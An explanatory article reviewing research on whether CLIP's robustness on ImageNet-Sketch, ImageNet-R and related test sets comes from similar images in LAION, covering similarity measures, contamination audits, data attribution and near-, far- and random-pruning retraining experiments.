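# Removing LAION images that resemble ImageNet test sets to test why CLIP is robust

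## CLIP, LAION and the test sets built around ImageNet

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI published in 2021. It learned from about 400 million web images and their accompanying text, and it can sort pictures into categories without further training. It also does unusually well on pictures that older image classifiers get wrong, such as pencil sketches, cartoons and objects photographed from odd angles. CLIP may have learned to recognise objects in a general way, or its very large training set may have contained pictures much like those in the tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed such pictures from LAION, a public collection of web images, then trained CLIP again on the rest and found that it kept most of its accuracy.

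### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how close they are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

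Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together, from scratch. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, with N = 32,768, and computes the cosine of every image with every text. Of these N² values, N belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatches. The step adjusts both encoders so that the cosines of the true pairs rise and those of the mismatches fall. More exactly, if uᵢ is the embedding of image i and vⱼ that of text j, the model assigns text j to image i with probability

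p(j | i) = exp(s · cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(uᵢ, vₖ)),

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and s is a scale factor that the model learns along with everything else, up to a ceiling of 100. The loss for the images is the average of −log p(i | i). The researchers computed the same quantity with images and texts exchanged, and trained on the mean of the two. They had first tried to make a model write out each caption. That model learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than one that predicted only which words a caption contained, and matching whole captions to images brought a further fourfold gain.

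A trained CLIP can serve as a classifier for almost any list of categories. To tell guitars, violins and banjos apart, the user writes "a photo of a guitar", "a photo of a violin" and "a photo of a banjo", and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the picture, and the answer is the phrase whose vector lies closest to the picture's. If the cosines were 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 (invented figures), then with s = 100 the formula above would give the guitar a probability of about 99.3%. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples for the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

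In computer vision, "zero-shot" usually means recognising kinds of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it more loosely, for datasets on which the model has not trained. CLIP's training data may well include thousands of pictures of guitars with the word "guitar" beside them, and some of those pictures may be drawings.

### ImageNet and its six test sets

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that for years drove progress in machine vision. Its standard training set, ImageNet-Train, has 1.28 million images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, according to *Big Transfer (BiT)* by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019). *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) quotes the instructions to the people who gathered these images, "photos only, no painting, no drawings". A model trained on ImageNet-Train therefore learns from very few drawings.

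Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested CLIP on six sets of images that share classes with ImageNet. The simplest is ImageNet-Val, the official validation set, which has 50,000 pictures, 50 per class, of the same kind as the training photographs.

ImageNet-V2 is an attempt to recreate the ImageNet test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, returned to Flickr, the source of the original images, kept to uploads from about the same period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Classifiers typically scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new photographs, which should have been no harder than the old ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates.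 Small choices in collecting a test set can evidently change scores a lot, even when the style of the pictures stays the same.

ImageNet-Sketch also changes the style of the images. Wang, Ge and colleagues built it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) to test ImageNet models outside their training domain. For each class, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, downloaded 100 images and removed unsuitable ones by hand. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated versions. The resulting set matches ImageNet-Val in classes and size. AlexNet, an early deep network, labelled about 12% of the sketches correctly, compared with the 56.5% that Recht and colleagues measured on ImageNet-Val.

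ImageNet-R, where the R stands for renditions, covers a wider range of images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced this set of 30,000 depictions of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly found on Flickr with search terms such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami" and "tattoo". Its creators chose the classes partly by how easily they could find renditions, which were easier to find for strawberries than for radiators, for example. This was sensible for testing ImageNet models, but it is a slight problem for testing a model trained on the web, because the model is most likely to have seen renditions of the classes that have plenty of them online.

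The last two sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, again consist of photographs. ImageNet-A contains pictures that ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet misclassify, so it is hard for that kind of model by construction. It has 7,500 images from 200 classes, according to *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and from unusual viewpoints. Of its 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet, and researchers normally score ImageNet models on those.

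Researchers call a test set "out of distribution" when its images differ systematically from those a model trained on. By convention, Sketch, R, A and ObjectNet are out of distribution, while Val and V2 are in-distribution. The four sets got their label from comparisons with ImageNet-Train, at a time when nearly every model in question had trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that these sets don't necessarily differ as much from a collection of web images. A pencil drawing of a magpie, for example, is unlike the images in ImageNet-Train but ordinary on the web.

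### LAION-400M and its deduplicated half

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, and most later replications have used the LAION collections instead, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, built the first LAION collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted every image that came with alt-text, the short description a web author can attach to a picture. They then dropped images under 5 kilobytes and descriptions under five characters, and removed repeats of the same address and text. Finally, they used OpenAI's CLIP to remove pairs where the cosine similarity between image and description was below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

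The LAION-400M release consists of web addresses, descriptions and embeddings, so users have to download the images themselves. Some links stop working over time, so no two laboratories have exactly the same set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues obtained 377 million images.

Many of those were repeats. A filter that compares addresses and texts will not detect the same product photograph in twenty online shops. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) finds such repeats by their content. It computes an embedding for each image with a pretrained CLIP model and groups the embeddings into 50,000 clusters. Within each cluster it compares every pair and treats two images as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. From each group of duplicates it keeps only the image farthest from the centre of the cluster. For 440 million images, clustering cuts the number of comparisons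 from about 190 quadrillion to under 5 trillion.

Abbas and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LAION-440M, a different selection from the LAION family. Half the images had at least one duplicate with a cosine similarity of 0.97 or more. One cluster held some 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Deleting near-duplicates until half the collection remained lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than half a percentage point, whereas deleting images at random lowered it much more.

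Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and applied it to their download. It left 199.8 million images, which they named LAION-200M. Their reason was practical. They needed to train CLIP many times over, and half the data means roughly half the work. The price was small, as their accuracies for one size of CLIP model show (in per cent):

| Training data | Val | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
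|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own data | 63.38 | 55.96 | 42.32 | 69.24 | 31.44 | 44.14 |
| LAION-400M | 62.94 | 55.14 | 49.39 | 73.48 | 21.64 | 43.94 |
| LAION-200M | 62.12 | 54.16 | 48.61 | 72.63 | 21.68 | 44.80 |

Models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-200M differ by less than one point on every test set. Both differ more from OpenAI's CLIP on some test sets, scoring higher on sketches and much lower on ImageNet-A. Experiments on LAION therefore test a model closely related to OpenAI's CLIP, and their results apply to the original only by analogy.

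The deduplication that reduced LAION-400M to LAION-200M did not take any test set into account. If LAION-400M had twenty copies of a drawing that is also in ImageNet-Sketch, LAION-200M will normally still have one. As a baseline, LAION-200M takes less compute to train on, but it is no cleaner than LAION-400M for testing CLIP.

### Had CLIP seen the test images?

Radford and colleagues reported CLIP's robustness as one of their main results. Across seven test sets with natural shifts, including the five discussed above other than ImageNet-Val, a conventional ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet-Val. CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. Later work traced this advantage mainly to the training data, but that leaves open whether the data help because they are varied or because they contain images like those in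 the test sets.

The CLIP paper gives a reason to suspect that CLIP's robustness depends on training images that resemble the test sets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CLIP scored only 88%, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for images resembling MNIST digits and found almost none. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and instead tries to avoid it, in the hope that with such a large training set "all data will be effectively in-distribution". On that reading, a high score on ImageNet-Sketch would be weak evidence that CLIP can handle unfamiliar images. But MNIST is only one case, and CLIP's failure there does not prove that all its successes depend on having seen similar images in training.

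Researchers were checking training data for leaked test images before CLIP. They could delete the copies before training, or train on everything and then check whether the model did better on the test images that had leaked. Kolesnikov and colleagues did both with BiT, an image classifier trained on JFT-300M, a collection of roughly 300 million images. Before training their main model, they removed every duplicate and near-duplicate of a test image, fewer than 50,000 images, and saw no drastic difference from a model trained with them. For the second check, they took a model trained on the full collection and removed the leaked images from the tests. Removing 6,470 images from the ImageNet test set changed the model's accuracy from 87.8% to 87.9%.

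Radford and colleagues measured the overlap between CLIP's training data and its test sets instead of removing duplicates before training, because removal requires knowing every future test in advance. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 datasets, set a threshold for each by inspecting the matches, and split each test set into images with a copy in the training data and images without. They estimated how much the copies inflated accuracy by subtracting the accuracy on images without copies from the accuracy on the whole set. The median overlap was 2.2%. Overall accuracy rarely shifted by more than 0.1 points, and the largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. They acknowledged that they could not verify how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images, and that the two parts of a test set might differ in difficulty. In one video dataset, many of the detected copies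 were black frames between scenes.

In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also audited a CLIP-like model that matches images with long descriptions. A copy-detection network flagged 1,195 suspicious pairs, and manual inspection confirmed 15 leaked images among 25,417. Removing them changed the average score by at most 0.02 points.

These audits agree, and they are fairly convincing about copies. But a training image can help a model a lot on a test image without being a copy of it. Abbas and colleagues distinguish duplicates, which derive from the same original picture, from redundant images, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks. A copy detector has to ignore redundant images, or it would flag far too many. Yet a model trained on five hundred line drawings of acoustic guitars is well prepared for another one, even by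 a different artist.

The CLIP paper estimates the effect of overlap by subtracting accuracy on clean test images, those with no copy in the training data, from accuracy on the full test set. This difference can't show how much CLIP benefits from look-alikes, training images that resemble a test image without being copies of it. A test sketch with five hundred close look-alikes in the training data still counts as clean. Accuracy on the clean images therefore already includes any benefit from look-alikes, and that benefit drops out of the difference. The result would be near zero whether CLIP generalised superbly or depended on look-alikes for almost every test image. For example, Radford and colleagues could rule out any overlap with ObjectNet because its photographs are newer than CLIP's training data, but the training data could still contain many pictures of overturned chairs. Measuring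 the effect of look-alikes requires removing them and training the model again.

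## Measuring how close training images are to test images

To find look-alikes among LAION's hundreds of millions of images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used CLIP itself. They computed embeddings of the training and test images with a pretrained CLIP model, ViT-B/16+, and used the cosine between two embeddings as the similarity of the two images. This model's image encoder is a vision transformer that works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For the retraining they chose ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and needs less compute. The model that measured similarity is therefore not the model being tested, but both are CLIP models with similar image encoders.

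This similarity can range from −1 to 1. For ImageNet-Sketch images, the similarity to the closest LAION image ranges from about 0.38, where LAION has no real counterpart, to almost 1, where LAION has a copy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues show sketches beside their closest LAION images at several values in this range, and the pairs look more alike as the value rises. They also cite earlier work in which CLIP similarity agreed well with human judgements of likeness.

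### Two nearest-neighbour similarities

The cosine compares two images, whereas the experiment has to compare an image with a whole dataset. Let D be a training set, T a test set and s(a, b) the cosine similarity of images a and b. Each training image xᵢ gets the value

s_train,i = max over all t in T of s(t, xᵢ),

which is its similarity to the closest test image. Each test image tᵢ gets the value

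s_test,i = max over all x in D of s(tᵢ, x),

its similarity to the closest training image. A small example with invented figures shows how they differ:

| Training image | Similarity to test sketch of a guitar | Similarity to test sketch of a magpie | s_train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a guitar | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Photograph of a guitar | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Drawing of a crow | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
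| **s_test** | **0.90** | **0.70** | |

Researchers can rank training images by s_train and delete the ones most similar to the test set first. The values of s_test show how well a training set covers each test image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used s_test to relate similarity to accuracy, compare LAION with ImageNet-Train, and set a deletion threshold for each test image.

Deleting the guitar drawing in the example lowers s_test for the guitar sketch from 0.90 to 0.60, because the photograph becomes its closest neighbour. In LAION, the next-closest neighbour is often almost as close, so lowering s_test can take many deletions. Because s_test is a maximum, it also doesn't measure how many training images are close to a test image. A test sketch with one training drawing at 0.90 gets the same value as a sketch with five hundred such drawings, although a model presumably learns more from the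 five hundred.

### LAION and ImageNet-Train compared

For each test image, Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked whether its nearest neighbour was in LAION-400M or in ImageNet-Train. They also counted test images with a near-duplicate, meaning a training image at an embedding distance below 0.05 (a cosine similarity above 0.95, if distance is one minus the cosine). Such pairs are usually the same picture with a small shift or crop.

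| Test set | Images | Nearest neighbour in LAION-400M (%) | With near-duplicate in LAION-400M | With near-duplicate in ImageNet-Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 97.94 | 1,553 | 18 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 87.88 | 297 | 104 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 63.24 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 47.39 | 5 | 10 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 38.95 | 24 | 10 |
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | 16.80 | 70 | 1,336 |

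The downloaded copy of LAION-400M is almost 300 times as large as ImageNet-Train, yet more than four fifths of ImageNet-Val images have their nearest neighbour in ImageNet-Train. For ImageNet-Sketch, the nearest neighbour is nearly always in LAION. So although ImageNet-Sketch is out of distribution for ImageNet models, LAION contains many images similar to it.

The percentages in the table show how often LAION has the nearest neighbour, not how much closer that neighbour is. LAION has the nearest neighbour for 63% of ObjectNet images, yet the distributions of s_test for the two training sets are much the same. The distributions are also similar for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-Train is clearly closer to ImageNet-Val, and LAION is clearly closer only to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which consist of renditions. If look-alikes explain CLIP's robustness, the effect should therefore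 show up mainly on those two sets.

The table also shows that an audit for near-duplicates would miss most of the sketches that closely resemble LAION-400M images. About 3% of the sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, but at least 48,000 others have a neighbour there that is closer than any image in ImageNet-Train. In LAION-200M, which leaves out repeats within LAION-400M, the table's percentages are only 0.5 to 3.5 points lower.

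Cherti and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, looked for copies without using CLIP. They searched LAION-400M with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the coarse pattern of light and dark in an image. They found matches for 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch, 3.80% of ImageNet-R, 1.35% of ImageNet-V2, 1.02% of ImageNet, 0.40% of ImageNet-A and 0.10% of ObjectNet. The CLIP-based near-duplicate counts, as shares of each test set, rank the six sets in the same order.

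The hash finds more matches than the embeddings on every test set, partly because some of its matches are false. Cherti and colleagues found false matches among sketches, mostly in pictures with a uniform background. But the hash also caught true copies with blurring, changed colours or added text, which may push a CLIP embedding past the 0.05 limit. When Cherti and colleagues removed the matched images from the tests, the accuracy of a large CLIP model went from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch, in line with the earlier audits for copies.

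### What a CLIP embedding can miss

Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted their measure to reflect both the object in a picture and the picture's style. CLIP is better suited to measuring similarity between objects. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. DINO learns from images without any text. They then collected image pairs with a similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same words, even in different styles, while those close only in DINO tended to share colours and style.

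Style evidently affects how close two images are in CLIP's embeddings, though perhaps less than it would in DINO's. If it had no effect, a photograph of a guitar would be about as close to a pencil sketch of a guitar as another sketch is. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val have the same 1,000 classes, but the nearest neighbour is in LAION rather than ImageNet-Train for 97.9% of ImageNet-Sketch images and 16.8% of ImageNet-Val images. A measure of content alone would be very unlikely to produce such a gap.

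CLIP can also place images close together when they look clearly different. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and a LAION collection for pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a successor to DINO. They found many, which differed in details such as the direction a dog faces, the number of objects or the viewpoint. The 0.95 threshold is as strict as the one for near-duplicates, so a few of the near-duplicates counted above may be different pictures.

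This sort of error does little harm here. A dog facing left has the same label as a dog facing right, and if CLIP wrongly groups unrelated images, the deletion removes too much and makes the test harsher. It is worse if CLIP gives a distant embedding to a LAION image that closely resembles a test image, because that image would stay in the training set and the retrained model could still learn from it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues believe they removed the vast majority of highly similar images but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they removed them all.

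There is also an argument for using a CLIP embedding to study a CLIP model. The retrained models probably embed images much as the measuring model does. If so, an image that CLIP's encoder places far from a test sketch may do little to help CLIP recognise that sketch, even if the two look similar to a person or are close in DINO's embedding. This is plausible, but confirming it would require searching with DINO embeddings and retraining again.

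Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead repeated the measurement with a much larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, which had itself trained on LAION-400M. For each test set, they correlated the nearest-neighbour similarities from the two models:

| Test set | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.86 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 |

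These high values make it unlikely that the results depend on some quirk of ViT-B/16+. They are weaker evidence that CLIP embeddings in general find the right images, because two models trained the same way can make the same mistakes. Tong and colleagues sorted the visual differences that CLIP overlooks into nine types and tested ten CLIP-style models on them, the largest with five billion parameters. Larger models and more data helped with two types, but the other seven remained difficult for all the models.

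Mayilvahanan and colleagues computed the correlations for neighbours in ImageNet-Train, but the deletions take place in LAION, where renditions are far more common. A correlation between similarity values also does not show that the two models have the same nearest neighbours. Both could give a sketch's closest image a similarity of 0.7, even if that image is different for each model.

The measure also ignores captions, which affect what CLIP learns. A drawing of a magpie with the caption "magpie, pencil on paper" can teach CLIP to connect such drawings with the word. The same drawing with the caption "wall art, 30 × 40 cm" teaches it much less, but both copies have the same embedding, so either both are removed or neither is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as finding the right image for a given sentence would also require an analysis of captions. They studied only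 classification, but even for that a model has to learn the class names from captions.

### Are the closest images the ones that matter?

Similarity is a proxy for how much a training image contributes to the model's answer on a test image, which is harder to measure. Data attribution research tries to estimate that contribution directly. The exact method is to delete a training example, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. This is infeasible for millions of examples, so attribution methods approximate it.

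One of these methods is TRAK, which Park and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. It treats the trained network as if its output changed linearly with its parameters. For each example it computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most improve the output on that example, and it shortens this very long vector by random projection. Let φᵢ be the shortened gradient of training example i, φ(z) that of the test example z, and Φ the matrix whose rows are all the φᵢ. The estimated influence of i on z is then roughly

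φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer for example i. The influence is large if both examples push the parameters the same way, particularly in a direction that few other examples share, and if the model has not yet fully learned example i. It can also be negative. TRAK averages these ingredients over several models trained on random parts of the data.

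Park and colleagues tested their method, TRAK, on a CLIP model trained on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. For each of 100 random image-caption pairs from the validation set, they deleted the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training data, and retrained the model from scratch ten times. The cosine similarity between the target image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Deleting the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by only 0.11, even though the neighbours were chosen by averaging image and text similarity.

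Their examples suggest why. One target photograph shows giraffes, which its caption describes only as "a couple of animals". Its nearest neighbours all show giraffes, but the examples with the highest TRAK scores have the same phrase in their captions, and some show other animals. Another target's nearest neighbour shows a polar bear and has a negative TRAK score. By this estimate, CLIP would match the target to its caption better if it had not been trained on the polar bear image.

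On this evidence, deleting training images by their similarity to test images can miss many of the most useful training examples. But the experiment measured only whether CLIP connects one image with one particular sentence, which is a narrower task than classification. The wording of other captions matters a great deal for that task and should matter less for classification, such as telling a guitar from a banjo.

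For ordinary classifiers, similarity does much better. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) ranked training images by their closeness to a test image in the embedding space of MoCo, another method that learns from images alone. They then looked for the fewest deletions that would make a retrained network misclassify the test image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, deleting up to 1,280 images was enough for 55% of 100 test images, compared with 28% when they used TRAK scores from 20 models. On ImageNet, fewer than 130 deletions were enough for 16 of 30 test images. They conclude that visually similar training images affect a prediction most.

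Differences in method help reconcile the two results. Singla and colleagues ranked only training images from the test image's own class, a restriction they found critical, so their method combines similarity with the label. LAION's closest equivalent to a label is the caption, which the measure of Mayilvahanan and colleagues doesn't use. The choice of embedding also mattered, as Singla and colleagues found smaller sets of decisive images with MoCo's embeddings than with those of a network trained on labels.

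More recent attribution work concerns image generators. *GUDA* (2026) objects that similarity in CLIP's space is an association and does not capture what would happen if the data were removed. In its experiments, similarity ranked groups of training images fairly well but was worse at identifying the most important group. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to produce embeddings in which an image's nearest neighbours are the training images with the most estimated influence on it. Searching these embeddings takes milliseconds, which makes it about as convenient as searching CLIP embeddings. With a comparable method for CLIP, researchers could remove LAION images based on their estimated influence rather than their similarity to test images.

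Measuring how much each training image influenced CLIP's predictions was hardly practical in 2023. Singla and colleagues report that TRAK scores for ImageNet took 160 gigabytes of storage with four models. At the same rate per image, LAION-200M would need about 6 terabytes per model, and each model would require computing 200 million gradients. Measuring similarity was practical, and it fits the hypothesis, which is about similarity. If CLIP stays accurate without the look-alikes, that is evidence against the hypothesis, whether or not other images had more influence.

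### Similar items and equivalent items in language models

In text, too, the training examples most similar to a test question are not always the most influential. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short passages containing facts, then deleted passages and trained it again. Deleting the passages with the highest TRAK scores lowered accuracy on the chosen facts by 34%. Deleting the passages worded most like the questions lowered it by 10%, and deleting those that state the facts lowered it by 12%. A model may learn that someone from Korea is Korean from a sentence about Bulgaria and Bulgarians.

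Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, added training data instead of deleting it. They separated items that merely have similar embeddings from "semantic duplicates", items with different wording whose solution also solves the test problem. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on one kind or the other. The semantic duplicates covered half of each test, and the table gives accuracy on problems that had no duplicate in the fine-tuning data (in per cent; ranges cover several versions of the data):

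| Test | Before fine-tuning | After semantic duplicates | After similar items that are not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 86.0–87.9 | 65.3–68.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 28.4–36.8 | 22.9 |

The contrast on MuSR is striking, but it isn't quite a fair test of similarity, because the closest items Spiesberger and colleagues could find had a cosine of only about 0.4. MBPP gives a better comparison, since its neighbours are much closer, but there the two kinds of data end up less than five points apart, with standard errors of about 3.5 points on each figure. On ZebraLogic even the semantic duplicates didn't help, and Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test. The study provides good evidence that similar embeddings are not enough to produce a gain, and weaker evidence that equivalent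 content reliably does.

High similarity still helped locate the duplicates. Among the candidate pairs from the programming tests, the share of true duplicates rose from almost none at the lowest similarities to between 60% and 85% above 0.8. Similarity may also be useful for pictures. A LAION image very close to a test sketch usually shows the same object in much the same style, and if its caption names the object, training on it could help CLIP classify the sketch. Deleting such images can directly test whether they matter to CLIP. If they do, accuracy should fall further after removing the closest images than after removing the same number at random.

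## How accuracy changes when the most similar images are removed in bulk

CLIP is more accurate on test images that have a close match in its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped the images in each test set by their similarity to the nearest LAION image, in intervals of 0.05, and calculated a CLIP model's accuracy for each group. The model correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch images that had no real counterpart in LAION (a similarity of about 0.38) and up to 69% of those that had a near-copy.

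The pattern was similar on the other test sets. For ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, Mayilvahanan and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.9 to 1.0 between similarity and accuracy, where 1.0 means that accuracy rises with every step up in similarity. These correlations are between group averages, so they are much higher than correlations across single images would be. The trend also held on two datasets unrelated to ImageNet. CLIP had to label celebrities as male or female in CelebA and tell land birds from water birds in Waterbirds.

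For an ImageNet-Sketch picture, the closest image in ImageNet-Train most often has a similarity of about 0.65, while the closest in LAION most often has a similarity of about 0.8. If accuracy rises with similarity, this difference could explain much of CLIP's lead over ImageNet models on sketches. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) raises the same suspicion and calls for cleaning the training data before testing robustness. It reports that even a small part of CLIP's original training data contains images similar to those in the natural test sets, but finding such images doesn't show how much they improve accuracy.

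Even taken at face value, the sketch figures suggest that having a close match in the training data only partly explains whether CLIP classifies a sketch correctly. CLIP was right on 35% of the sketches without a counterpart, whereas guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. It also got nearly a third of the sketches wrong when it had trained on something almost identical, perhaps because the captions did not name the object.

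### Why the correlation is not proof

Images that are easier to recognise tend to have more similar images in LAION. A guitar drawn from the front with a clean outline looks like thousands of other guitar drawings, while one drawn from the end of its neck looks like very few and is harder to recognise. CLIP would probably do better on the front view even if it had never seen a drawing of a guitar, because that view also looks more like an ordinary photograph of a guitar.

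The geometry of CLIP's embeddings may strengthen this effect. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) define an image's conformity as its average cosine similarity to the other images in a representative dataset. On MS COCO, they found that images with common themes lie close to the average embedding and have high conformity, while images with rare themes lie farther out. Images with common themes are therefore likely to have closer nearest neighbours too, but this is an inference, since Levi and Gilboa measured average similarity and not similarity to the nearest neighbour.

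Radford and colleagues had the reverse problem in their audit for copies. On the video dataset Kinetics-700, CLIP seemed to be about 20% less accurate on images with a copy in the training data, because those images included black frames, which no model could classify.

The correlation is also weaker in some settings. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models further on labelled images in several styles, then tested them on a style they had held back. Similarity to the nearest LAION-400M image predicted accuracy only somewhat. The cosine similarity between the image and the text of its correct label, which they measured before the further training, was a much better predictor. Accuracy was almost zero for some images with a low cosine similarity and close to perfect for those with a high one.

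Teterwak and colleagues conclude that having similar images in the training data is not enough, and that the model must also learn them well. This conclusion is reasonable but doesn't refute the similarity explanation. Zero-shot CLIP classifies an image by comparing this same cosine, between the image and its correct label, with the cosines for the other labels, so it is close to being a measure of success. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about how an image came to match its label well, and training on similar images may be one cause.

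### Near-pruning, far-pruning and random removal

To find out whether similar images cause higher accuracy, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from LAION-200M and trained CLIP again. They ranked the images by s_train, their similarity to the closest image in a given test set, and removed 50, 100 or 150 million of them in one of three ways. Near-pruning removes the most similar images first, far-pruning removes the least similar first, and random removal ignores similarity.

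They did the near-pruning and far-pruning separately for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val. With the three random cuts, this made 15 training sets. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on each set for 32 passes through the data, which took several days on eight A100 graphics processors. Because the number of passes was fixed, a model with half the images also trained for half as long. Random removal controls for this, since it shortens training by the same amount.

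Near-pruning reduced accuracy on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val much faster than removing the same number of images at random. Far-pruning did hardly any damage until fewer than 100 million images were left. After the 100 million images least like ImageNet-Sketch were removed, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 50.21%, compared with 48.61% for all of LAION-200M. The corresponding figures for ImageNet-Val were 62.79% and 62.12%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that dissimilar images contribute nothing to performance on these tests and act more like noise. The gains are small enough to be partly luck, but it is striking that accuracy did not fall when the model had half the data and half the training.

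All the models were tested on the same images, so differences in difficulty between those images can't explain why near-pruning lowered accuracy more than random removal did. The larger drop must have come from something about the deleted training images.

The drop in accuracy also depended on which test set was used to rank the images. Near-pruning with ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy more on the renditions in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, while near-pruning with ImageNet-Val lowered it more on the photographs in ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Both lowered accuracy on all six test sets, so the deleted images also helped on test sets other than the one used to select them.

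### Did near-pruning just remove the best images?

The drop in accuracy may have another cause. LAION contains many blurry pictures and useless captions, and the images closest to ImageNet's test sets may be the best ones in the collection. A model trained without them would then do worse on any task.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked whether near-pruning removes the best images by measuring accuracy on two test sets that look nothing like ImageNet, MNIST and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). If it did, accuracy should have fallen on these test sets too. In several cases, near-pruning instead raised accuracy, while far-pruning lowered it. They conclude that the images removed by near-pruning are not better for every task, and that losing them lowers accuracy only on test sets like ImageNet.

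The check rules out quality in that very general sense, but it is less informative about quality for recognising objects. A sharp, well-lit picture of a single object with an accurate caption is probably excellent training material for any test of everyday objects but of little use for reading digits. Near-pruning may have removed many such pictures, and testing on two sets of digits can't establish whether it did. Photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes would have made a more demanding test.

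### The same cuts in ImageNet-Train

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also applied near-pruning and far-pruning to ImageNet-Train, using the same CLIP embeddings and the same two test sets. They then trained ResNet-18, a small conventional classifier, on the remaining images. Removing similar images again lowered accuracy more than removing dissimilar or random ones. The effect was generally weaker than for CLIP, both in percentage points and as a share of the unpruned model's accuracy.

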